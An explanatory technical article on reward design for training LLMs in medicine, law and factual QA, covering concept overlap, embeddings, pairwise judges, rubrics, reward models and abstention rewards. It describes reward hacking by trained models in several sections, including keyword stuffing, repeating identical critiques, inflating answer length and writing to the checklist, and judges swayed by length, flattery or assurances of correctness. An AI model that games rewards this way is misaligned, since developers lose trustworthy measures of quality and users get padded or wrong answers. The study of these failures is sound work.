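The answer gives the opposite advice, which is dangerous. Some concept measures count only certain types of concept. *ACI-BENCH* (2023) describes one for clinical notes that is limited to groups such as drugs, disorders and anatomy. With that restriction, the only concepts counted in either sentence are metformin and kidney failure, so F1 = 2 · 2 / (2 + 2) = 1. A linker without the restriction might recognise "contraindicated" as a third concept in the reference, but the score would still be 2 · 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. Under the restricted measure, a correct answer such as "Don't take it if your kidneys have stopped working" might match only one of the two concepts and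 score 0.67, or match neither and score 0.

The linker Tanna and Jindal used also makes mistakes, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.67 on a labelled clinical sample. If its errors in two texts were independent, a perfect paraphrase of the reference would score only about 0.52. A word-for-word copy scores 1 because the linker makes the same mistakes in both texts. The reward therefore still favours the reference's wording, even though the ontology was supposed to make wording irrelevant.

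### Keyword stuffing

A model can raise an overlap score by listing terms that might be in the reference. This is keyword stuffing, and it works best when the score is pure recall. *UMASS_BioNLP at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023) uses such a measure, the share of a reference's clinical terms that a text contains, to evaluate synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. That may be harmless for evaluation, but it would make a poor reward. Suppose a reference contains three concepts:

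| Answer | Concepts named | Concepts shared | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| List of terms | 20 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Recall gives the list a higher score, while F1 gives the correct answer a higher score because every extra term lowers precision. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a real case of the same problem. The researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for the share of a human's points that it covered. The model produced far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell. F1 worked better at first, but in long runs the model learned to repeat identical critiques, so the researchers had the program that compared critiques check for repetition.

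Counting each concept once removes the benefit of repetition, but F1 still leaves some reason to guess. Adding a concept raises the expected score if its chance of being in the reference exceeds m / (g + n), which is half the current F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.4 therefore gains from any extra concept with more than a 20% chance of matching. The worst answers have the most to gain from guessing. Giving precision more weight, as F0.5 does, reduces the incentive to guess. An answer with an F0.5 of 0.4 gains only from concepts with more than a 32% chance of matching.

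A cap limits how much reward an answer can gain by adding domain terms. If a reward counts an answer's k distinct domain terms without a reference, scoring them as min(k, 3)/3 gives no extra reward after the third term. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that carry out tasks in many steps. Its method compares a failed attempt with a successful one and credits each step of the successful attempt at most once, so repeating a good step adds no reward.

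### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used it to train a model that explains answers to Italian medical school entrance exams. The embedding network had 600 million parameters and scored each explanation in one pass.

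In their data, almost any two explanations had a high cosine similarity. They therefore subtracted the answer's similarity to an average embedding from its similarity to the reference, and multiplied the difference by four to spread scores over roughly 0 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in training a model to translate and write headlines in Tibetan. Its reward is zero when the cosine is below a threshold τ, and (cosine − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. With τ = 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.5.

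Stretching the similarity scores matters because both teams added other rewards. Without it, cosines between 0.85 and 0.95 would have little influence beside a format check that gives a reward of 0 or 1. If similarity were the only reward, stretching would make no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Pappone and colleagues had three language models compare the exam explanations in pairs, then turned the results into Elo ratings. The model trained with the embedding reward scored 1554, compared with 1507 for ROUGE-L and 1481 for an LLM judge. The 47-point gap between the first two means the embedding-trained model should win about 57% of their comparisons. In a separate test, all three rewards gave the same accuracy of about 58%, so the advantage was in how other models judged the explanations. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges preferred their model's headlines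 to those from supervised training, and that their model kept more of its ability in Chinese.

Embeddings register negation poorly, which is a serious fault in a reward for factual text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two small edits to a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. A reward based on this similarity would score the contradiction higher than the harmless rewording. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose models fail a similar test with a short news headline, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) finds high similarity between a scientific answer and its negation.

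Models can also exploit these scores by mixing languages. Zhang and colleagues used a multilingual embedding network, so an answer that mixed Tibetan with another language could still score well. They added a rule that scores text 1 if its script is consistent and 0 if it is mixed. A designer can look for such weaknesses before training by scoring a few dozen references against their negations, translations and shuffled versions.

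### A judge that compares two answers

An LLM judge can read the question, so it can tell that the colon passage doesn't answer a question about lung cancer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a pairwise judge to their factuality reward to catch off-topic answers like the one about immigration law. Its score is

r(x, y) = 1 if the judge prefers y to y₀, and 0 otherwise,

where y₀ is the starting model's answer to the same question x. The starting model is also the judge. For each answer the policy writes, it first writes its own answer and then decides which of the two is better. The result enters the total reward with a weight of 0.1, so a win is worth as much as ten percentage points of factual precision.

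They chose this design because it directly tracks whether training is making the model less helpful, and because it needs no separate copy of the model to produce the comparison answers. It still takes the most compute of the four methods, since the judge writes a full answer before each verdict. A designer could save much of that compute by generating one comparison answer per prompt and reusing it for the whole group.

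The judge provides less signal when the policy wins or loses nearly every comparison. With four answers per prompt and independent verdicts, the chance that all four get the same verdict is 12.5% if the policy wins half the time and 66% if it wins 90% of the time. When all four verdicts match, the judge adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect. If the policy wins nearly every comparison, comparing its answers with a stronger model's would restore some signal. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced the method at a smaller scale, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers about a third of the time. Those wins contributed 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

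A pairwise judge measures general quality, of which relevance is only one part. Judges tend to favour long answers, as Li and colleagues note, so a policy may win by writing more. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge and did not try a stronger one. Asking the judge only whether the answer addresses the question would isolate relevance better but would no longer check overall helpfulness. Rubrics can also make the criteria explicit.

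### Choosing a method

Before writing a domain reward, a designer should check whether it is the users' questions or the model's answers that fall outside the field. If users ask a hospital assistant for Python code, the questions are off topic, and there are easier ways to handle that than a domain reward.

The cheapest is an instruction to refuse anything off topic, but its success depends heavily on the model. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave open models the instructions of 21 specialised assistants, then asked them suitable questions and plainly unrelated ones. These are some of the results in English:

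| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-3, 235 billion | 99.1% | 99.3% |

A separate filter can check each prompt before the model sees it. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained small classifiers to decide whether a user's prompt fits the assistant's instructions. The best had an F1 of 0.99 and took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on a modest graphics processor. Embedding similarity with a fixed threshold had an F1 of only 0.59, because it missed 58% of the off-topic prompts. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test prompts, so results with real users may be lower. The general filter in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which allows or blocks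 requests, also adds little delay, with a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds.

Supervised training can also teach a model to refuse. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, found that this training worked best when the examples of unwanted requests were diverse, and that most of the methods they tried worked well with as few as 128 examples. With less variety, the training generalised poorly. In one experiment, a model learned to accept several language tasks and to refuse mathematics and programming. It refused only 28% of other kinds of request. A small classifier applied to the model's internal activations refused 91% of them, but also 19% of the requests it should have accepted. A developer could reasonably start with a filter and a few hundred examples of refusing varied requests, and consider reinforcement learning only if those fail.

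If the questions are already within the field, a domain reward adds little to a good measure of answer relevance, because an answer to an oncology question is nearly always about oncology. A domain reward makes more sense when there is no question to answer, such as when a model writes sample texts for a field. Concept overlap can also help where exact names matter and good references exist, for example in clinical notes that must name the right drug, but it still needs another check for negation and truth.

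A reward for domain vocabulary can make answers worse for lay readers. The earlier explanation of a pacemaker that mentions "electrical stimulation of the myocardium" probably shares more concepts with a cardiology textbook than the one that mentions "small pulses". If a textbook supplied the reference and the two answers were otherwise equal, even a tiny weight on vocabulary would give the technical answer the full advantage of +1 in a GRPO group of two. Tanna and Jindal's judge also considers terminology, and they tested on exam questions, so their results don't show whether patients would understand the answers. When answers are meant for patients, designers can use plain-language references or drop the vocabulary term from the reward.

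## Using expert checklists and trained reward models in specialist fields

A rubric, or list of grading criteria, suits questions with many good answers because a judge can check whether an answer meets a criterion, such as giving a particular warning, without needing a reference answer with the same wording. Experts can write the criteria, or a language model can draft them from an expert's answer.

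### From marks to a reward

Take the invented prompt "My chest has felt tight for 20 minutes and my left arm aches. What should I do?" A rubric for it might contain these criteria and points:

- Tells the user to call an ambulance now: +5
- Says that this could be a heart attack: +3
- Advises against driving to hospital: +2
- Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes: −4
- Rules out a heart problem: −4

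An LLM judge marks each criterion as present or absent. Mahmoud and colleagues convert such marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

r = (positive points earned + penalty points avoided) / (all points, ignoring signs).

The denominator here is 18.

| Answer | Points earned | Penalty points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: "Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack, so don't drive yourself." | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
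| Nearly complete: "Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack." | 8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Abstention: "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Delay: "This could be a heart attack. Rest for an hour, then call an ambulance if it still hurts." | 3 | 4 | 0.39 |
| False reassurance: "It's a pulled muscle, not your heart. Rest until it passes." | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The abstention gets 0.44 just for avoiding both penalties. This does no harm in GRPO because every answer starts from the same 0.44, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

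### Rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models use reference answers to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the rubrics in two ways. In the explicit method, a judge marks each criterion and a formula adds up the weights. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

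The implicit method worked best. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Generic criteria applied to every prompt, such as "response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

A further experiment used 1,000 HealthBench prompts to compare sources of rubrics, all with the implicit method:

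| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers. Showing one to the judge added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on rubrics, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the training helps more generally.

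### Eight ways to turn marks into a reward

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs*, investigated how the formula that combines the marks affects training. A simple option is pass/fail, which rewards an answer only if it meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one. Their "Hybrid" formula gives partial credit:

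r = max(0, 15s − 4.5ρ), plus 5 if the answer is perfect.

Here s is the share of the positive points that the answer earned, and ρ is the share of the penalty points that it incurred. If the five answers about chest pain formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be:

| Answer | Pass/fail | Weighted sum | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +2.00 | +1.26 | +1.66 |
| Nearly complete | −0.50 | +0.95 | +0.65 |
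| Abstention | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.86 |
| Delay | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| False reassurance | −0.50 | −1.50 | −0.86 |

Pass/fail rewards discourage the nearly complete answer as strongly as the false reassurance. If the group had no perfect answer, all the rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Under Hybrid, scores can't fall below zero, so the false reassurance gets the same score as "I don't know". Without that floor, the false reassurance would rank last, but the answer that delays the ambulance would still score higher than "I don't know" unless the penalty were larger.

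Ahmadi and colleagues took the heart-related prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset. They used half for supervised training and half for GRPO, and dropped prompts with fewer than four criteria from the GRPO half. The policy was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they could train on one workstation GPU. It wrote six answers to a prompt in each of 1,000 steps, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each criterion in a separate call.

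They applied eight formulas to the judge's marks for the same 6,000 answers and trained models with three of the formulas. The last column gives accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench prompts. Accuracy before GRPO was 0.362.

| Formula | Answers with a non-zero reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0.35% | Not trained |
| Threshold-linear | 10.0% | Not trained |
| Negative-penalty | 34.0% | Not trained |
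| Linear | 62.2% | Not trained |
| Exponential | 62.2% | Not trained |
| Hybrid | 62.2% | 0.498 |
| Complexity-aware | 62.2% | 0.502 |
| Neural | 100% | No significant gain |

Only 21 answers passed, so under pass/fail scoring at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have given the policy nothing to learn from. One answer got zero despite earning 92% of the positive points. The study did not train a model with pass/fail scoring, but these results make it a poor choice for long rubrics. The result for Neural shows that non-zero rewards aren't enough either.

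It is less clear why Hybrid and Complexity-aware did so well. The researchers also trained models with the explicit and implicit methods from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and these models reached only 0.396 and 0.412. The explicit method gives partial credit too, so sparse rewards can't explain its lower score. The researchers attribute Complexity-aware's result partly to a bonus that its formula gives to prompts with many criteria. However, this bonus multiplies the rewards of all six answers to a prompt by the same number, which doesn't change their advantages in GRPO. Hybrid also did about as well without such a bonus.

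Answer length may partly explain these results, since a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. The Hybrid and Complexity-aware models took nearly 10 seconds per answer, compared with about 6 for the other trained models. GPT-OSS-120B also judged both the training and the test answers, so the test scores could contain the same errors as the training reward.

A clinician co-author reviewed 56 answers from the Complexity-aware model. She found 61% acceptable and rated only one unsafe, but judged that eight (14%) could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. Only one answer contained a wrong fact. More often, the model failed to ask for missing information (nine cases) or to send the patient to emergency care (five). The review covered only the trained model, so it can't show whether GRPO made the answers safer.

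Anyone who reuses these rubrics should check that the sign of each weight fits the wording of its criterion. An illustrative rubric in the heart study gives −2 points to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", so a judge that correctly marks this as present would take two points from a safe answer. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfall criteria as good behaviour and give them positive weights during training, but an example from their science dataset has the same mismatch.

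### A reward model for legal writing

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to divide the quality of Chinese legal answers into three dimensions:

- Style covers precise terms, objective wording and sentence structure. A program compares the answer's vocabulary, sentence lengths and common phrases with those of 1,000 real judgments.
- Element covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. An LLM judge scores each of these from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average.
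- Chain covers whether the reasoning is complete, correct, in a logical order and free of repetition. A program checks this if the task prescribes the steps, and an LLM judge does so otherwise.

These rubrics often give the same score to answers of different quality, so the researchers used them to create training data for reward models, which can rank tied answers. Five language models answered each question, and the answers were scored with the rubrics. Pairs with different scores became examples of a better and a worse answer. The researchers trained a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each dimension, using only 2,244 pairs for the element dimension.

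They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, first on example answers and then with GRPO. For comparison, they ran GRPO with simpler rewards, which checked only the final answer for element and chain and used ROUGE for style.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Then GRPO with a simple reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
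| Then GRPO with a trained reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The trained reward models did best on all three dimensions, but they beat both alternatives by a large margin only on element. On questions about the length of a prison sentence, accuracy rose from 46.8% after supervised training to 56.7%. On financial calculations it rose from 81.8% to 89.8%, whereas the final-answer reward lowered it to 75.8%.

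The legal taxonomy may not have produced these gains. In a separate test of picking the best of five answers, a general-purpose reward model scored 68.0 on element, ahead of the legal model's 66.3. The researchers did not train a policy with the general model, which would have been a useful comparison. They also merged their three reward models into one, but it recognised good legal style with only 69.8% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the separate style model.

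### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many specialist assistants retrieve documents and then answer from them. A good answer is faithful to the documents and relevant to the question. If the documents don't contain the answer, the assistant should decline to answer.

General reward models are bad at judging when a response should decline to answer. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of responses where the documents did not contain enough information to answer and the better response was a refusal. A leading 27-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal in only 23.2% of pairs, and a related 8-billion-parameter model in 8.0%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. A policy trained with such a model would learn to answer when it should decline.

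The researchers built better training data from an existing set of search questions. Several language models answered each question from the retrieved documents, and another model labelled the answers. When the documents contained an answer, the preferred response was relevant and supported by them, while the rejected one was irrelevant or unsupported. When the documents contained no answer, the preferred response was a refusal. To make these cases difficult, the researchers used questions for which the key documents were missing but related ones remained.

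Trained on only 4,000 such pairs, a 24-billion-parameter reward model scored the right refusal higher 81.6% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model. Accuracy fell to 56.9% when the same model was trained without the documents, so a reward model for this purpose needs to be given the same documents as the policy. The model trained with the documents was still weaker than some general models at recognising complete summaries.

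Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, also trained a policy. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare 35,000 pairs of answers for hallucination, completeness, verbosity and, for questions, whether the answer referred to its sources. They told it to give more weight to the first two. A reward model trained on its choices agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of new pairs, whereas the best existing reward model agreed on 75.9%. People agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 pairs, so the reward model probably learned some preferences that are particular to o3-mini.

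The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt and was then trained, with supervised learning, to reproduce the one with the highest reward. After one round, human raters preferred the new model's answers in 66% of 150 comparisons. The automated judge, o3-mini, chose them 68% of the time on a larger test set, so both human and automated evaluation showed an improvement.

### Criteria that miss what matters

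Rubrics tend to reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking whether content was true or penalising unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

The trained model followed these incentives. The share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. In the medical run with the stronger grader, answers became 2.8 times as long. In the split between judges described earlier, those who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, and those who didn't preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85,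 relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

There is little evidence yet that adding negative criteria fixes this. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without such criteria. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which errors another model will make, so experts may need to write the criteria. HealthBench may also be a poor test of negative criteria, because 76% of the weight in its rubrics rewards responses for what they include.

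Another remedy is to combine the rubric with a separate check of correctness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions, and found that the combination did better than either reward alone. This only indirectly supports checking the facts in a long medical answer, because the study applied the two rewards to different questions.

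### Judges that favour length or confidence

Judges have their own biases, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that include assurances of their correctness. Supporters of rubrics argue that a narrow question, such as whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects, leaves less room for bias than a request for an overall rating.

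Gunjal and colleagues found that judges of every size were better at telling a physician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened version when they had a rubric, and small judges improved most. The choice of judge still matters. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers, training with the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95.

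Paying for a stronger judge than GPT-OSS-120B may not help much. On a measure of agreement with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and three frontier models scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

### The cost of experts and judges

HealthBench's criteria were written by 262 physicians, which few developers could afford. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that experts can write reference answers and have a model write the rubrics from them, since those rubrics did slightly better than the physicians' own. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score fell by 3.9 points.

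A rubric made this way can turn one expert's choice into a rule. For a patient with severe acidosis, one reference answer recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. The rubric gives five of its 22 positive points to that dose, so an answer that argues for a different dose would lose almost a quarter of the available credit. A second expert could check a rubric for such criteria much faster than write one from scratch.

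Judging can also be slow. Each training run in the heart study took about 26 hours, mostly because the judge checked every criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges mark the whole rubric in one call. When they tried separate calls on medical answers, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so a single call is probably good enough.

### Models that write to the checklist

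Some criteria recur across many prompts, so a model can learn one trick that satisfies them everywhere. For example, starting every answer with a bulleted summary may earn credit for good organisation regardless of the answer's content. *Rubric Dropout* partly counters this by randomly hiding criteria during training. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak, according to a stronger judge. Hiding about half the criteria reduced the loss to 16.4 points. On medical questions, the benefit late in training was smaller, between zero and three points depending on the model's size.

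Repeated criteria weaken this defence. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Stopping training at the right time helped more than dropout. On science questions, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, whereas the model trained with half the criteria hidden averaged 57.4 late in training. The stronger judge is expensive, but a developer needs it only for occasional checks on a small set of prompts, so using it to choose which version of the model to keep is probably worth the money, with or without dropout.

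## Scoring short answers as right, wrong or declined

The question about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize needs no checklist, because a reply can be checked against one reference answer, "1911". The designer still has to decide how a program will detect a match and what reward to give for declining to answer, which strongly affects how often the trained model guesses.

### Matching an answer to a reference

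Exact match is the strictest rule, and a looser one accepts any answer that contains the reference. A graded rule uses Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both. These rules need almost no compute but, like the word-overlap scores described earlier, they don't account for meaning.

*Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules with language models that act as verifiers. The researchers used 638,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics, and removed the multiple-choice options so that the policy had to write its answer. Only 45.4% of the reference answers were single-word numbers or expressions, which a rule can check fairly easily.

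Their verifier takes the question, the last line of the answer and the reference, and outputs yes or no. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging it without one, and different models usually give the same verdict. On these questions, the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa above 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts.

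A verifier can give a hard score of 1 or 0, or a soft score equal to the probability it assigns to "yes", so a doubtful match might score 0.6. The table shows the test accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy after training with each reward under three algorithms that, like GRPO, favour answers with above-average rewards. The policy's accuracy was 15.0% before training and 23.1% after supervised training on the reference answers.

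| Reward | Score | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Hard | 24.2% | 25.0% | 26.3% |
| Rule | Soft (Jaccard) | 20.3% | 21.4% | 16.6% |
| 72B verifier | Hard | 26.6% | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| 72B verifier | Soft | 30.3% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| Trained 7B verifier | Hard | 27.3% | 29.1% | 28.1% |
| Trained 7B verifier | Soft | 31.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |

Both verifiers did better than the rules, and the small one did about as well as the large one. Soft scores helped with two of the three algorithms but made almost no difference on school mathematics, where matches are easier to judge. In GRPO, soft scores would turn trivial differences between right answers into large advantages, as with the domain classifier. Su and colleagues largely avoided this by normalising rewards over a whole batch.

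The gap widened as the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000. Accuracy with the hard rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while accuracy with the trained verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. These comparisons probably overstate the verifiers' advantage somewhat, since Qwen2.5-72B also graded the test answers. A verifier also needs the checks for loopholes described earlier.

### When a guess pays

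Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −c and an abstention earns a. If the policy's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−c) = p(1 + c) − c.

This is greater than a when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c).

A right/wrong reward scores "I don't know" like any other reply that doesn't match the reference, so a = −c and the threshold is zero. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits this argument to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The argument also applies to tests, because a developer who chooses between models by accuracy alone favours the one that guesses.

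| Right | Wrong | Abstention | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |

The last row shows the answer rewards from KnowRL, a method discussed below. Dividing them by two gives a = c = 0.5, so the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. By the same reasoning, Chen and colleagues' contradiction-based reward has a threshold of 100%, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing.

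Training has this effect even if the policy doesn't calculate p. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, a policy that gets a certain kind of question right 30% of the time earns −0.4 on average when it attempts one. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to abstain on such questions, provided it can tell them apart from the ones it usually gets right.

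A designer can also choose the threshold t first and, with a = 0, set c = t/(1 − t), which is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for one of 90%. However, GRPO weakens such large penalties. Take groups with one abstention and three attempts, c = 9, and a question that the policy gets right 80% of the time. The policy should learn to abstain, because 80% is below the 90% threshold. But in 51% of these groups all three attempts are right, which gives the abstention an advantage of −1.73. In groups with a single wrong answer, the reward of −9 inflates the standard deviation, so the abstention's advantage is only +0.42. Its average advantage over all groups is −0.63, so training favours answering. For groups like these, the break-even point is about 65%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would restore it to 90%.

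### Training with three outcomes

Wei and colleagues used the simplest reward that separates abstentions from errors: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained a second version with a right/wrong reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer. Consider a GRPO group with one abstention and three wrong answers:

| Answer | Right/wrong reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
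|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Each wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

This group has no effect on the policy under the right/wrong reward, but it makes abstention more likely under the three-valued reward. If one of the three wrong answers were right instead, the abstention's advantage would fall to +0.30, and if two were right, it would fall to −0.30. In general, an abstention has a positive advantage when fewer than half of the attempted answers in its group are right, which matches the 50% threshold.

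Wei and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and three other benchmarks: Natural Questions, which mostly needs one fact per question, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several. The table gives the results for Llama with retrieved documents. Each cell shows the share of all questions answered wrongly, which they use as the hallucination rate, followed by the share answered correctly.

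| Benchmark | Before training | Right/wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.5% / 48.8% | 39.5% / 60.3% | 19.4% / 56.6% |
| Natural Questions | 50.7% / 44.9% | 40.5% / 59.5% | 24.9% / 53.7% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% / 44.6% | 37.0% / 62.9% | 14.9% / 52.3% |
| MuSiQue | 73.0% / 12.5% | 73.7% / 26.1% | 15.9% / 15.0% |

The right/wrong reward produced more correct answers on every benchmark but almost eliminated abstention. On CRAG, the three-valued reward gave 3.7 points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least 18% as much harm as a right answer does good. This threshold is highest for HotpotQA, at 48%. The three-valued reward is therefore better on all four benchmarks if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good.

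Without retrieved documents, a model gains less reward from careful reading and more from abstaining. Llama's average hallucination rate fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's hallucination rate fell further, from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its accuracy also fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

The Llama model abstained mostly on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the right/wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike its training data, the abstaining model declined only 2.7% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" through supervised training abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

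Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstention, using Llama on CRAG with retrieval:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with its reward, as the formula predicts. The paper recommends the neutral reward because it gives the best "truthfulness" score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention is worth half as much as a right answer, the reward of 0.5 scores higher than the neutral one, 51.6 to 49.2. A designer should decide what an abstention is worth to users and set the reward to match.

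The choice of verifier mattered even more. When a simple rule replaced the language model that checked answers during training, the hallucination rate fell to 3.6%, but truthfulness fell to −3.6 because the model got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions. The break-even formula may explain this. If a verifier rejects a share f of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, an attempt earns 1 with probability p(1 − f), so the threshold rises from t to t/(1 − f). At t = 50%, rejecting 40% of right answers raises the threshold to 83%, and if the verifier rejects half or more, answering never earns more on average than abstaining. A strict string match is therefore riskier with a three-valued reward than with a right/wrong one, where a model gains nothing by abstaining.

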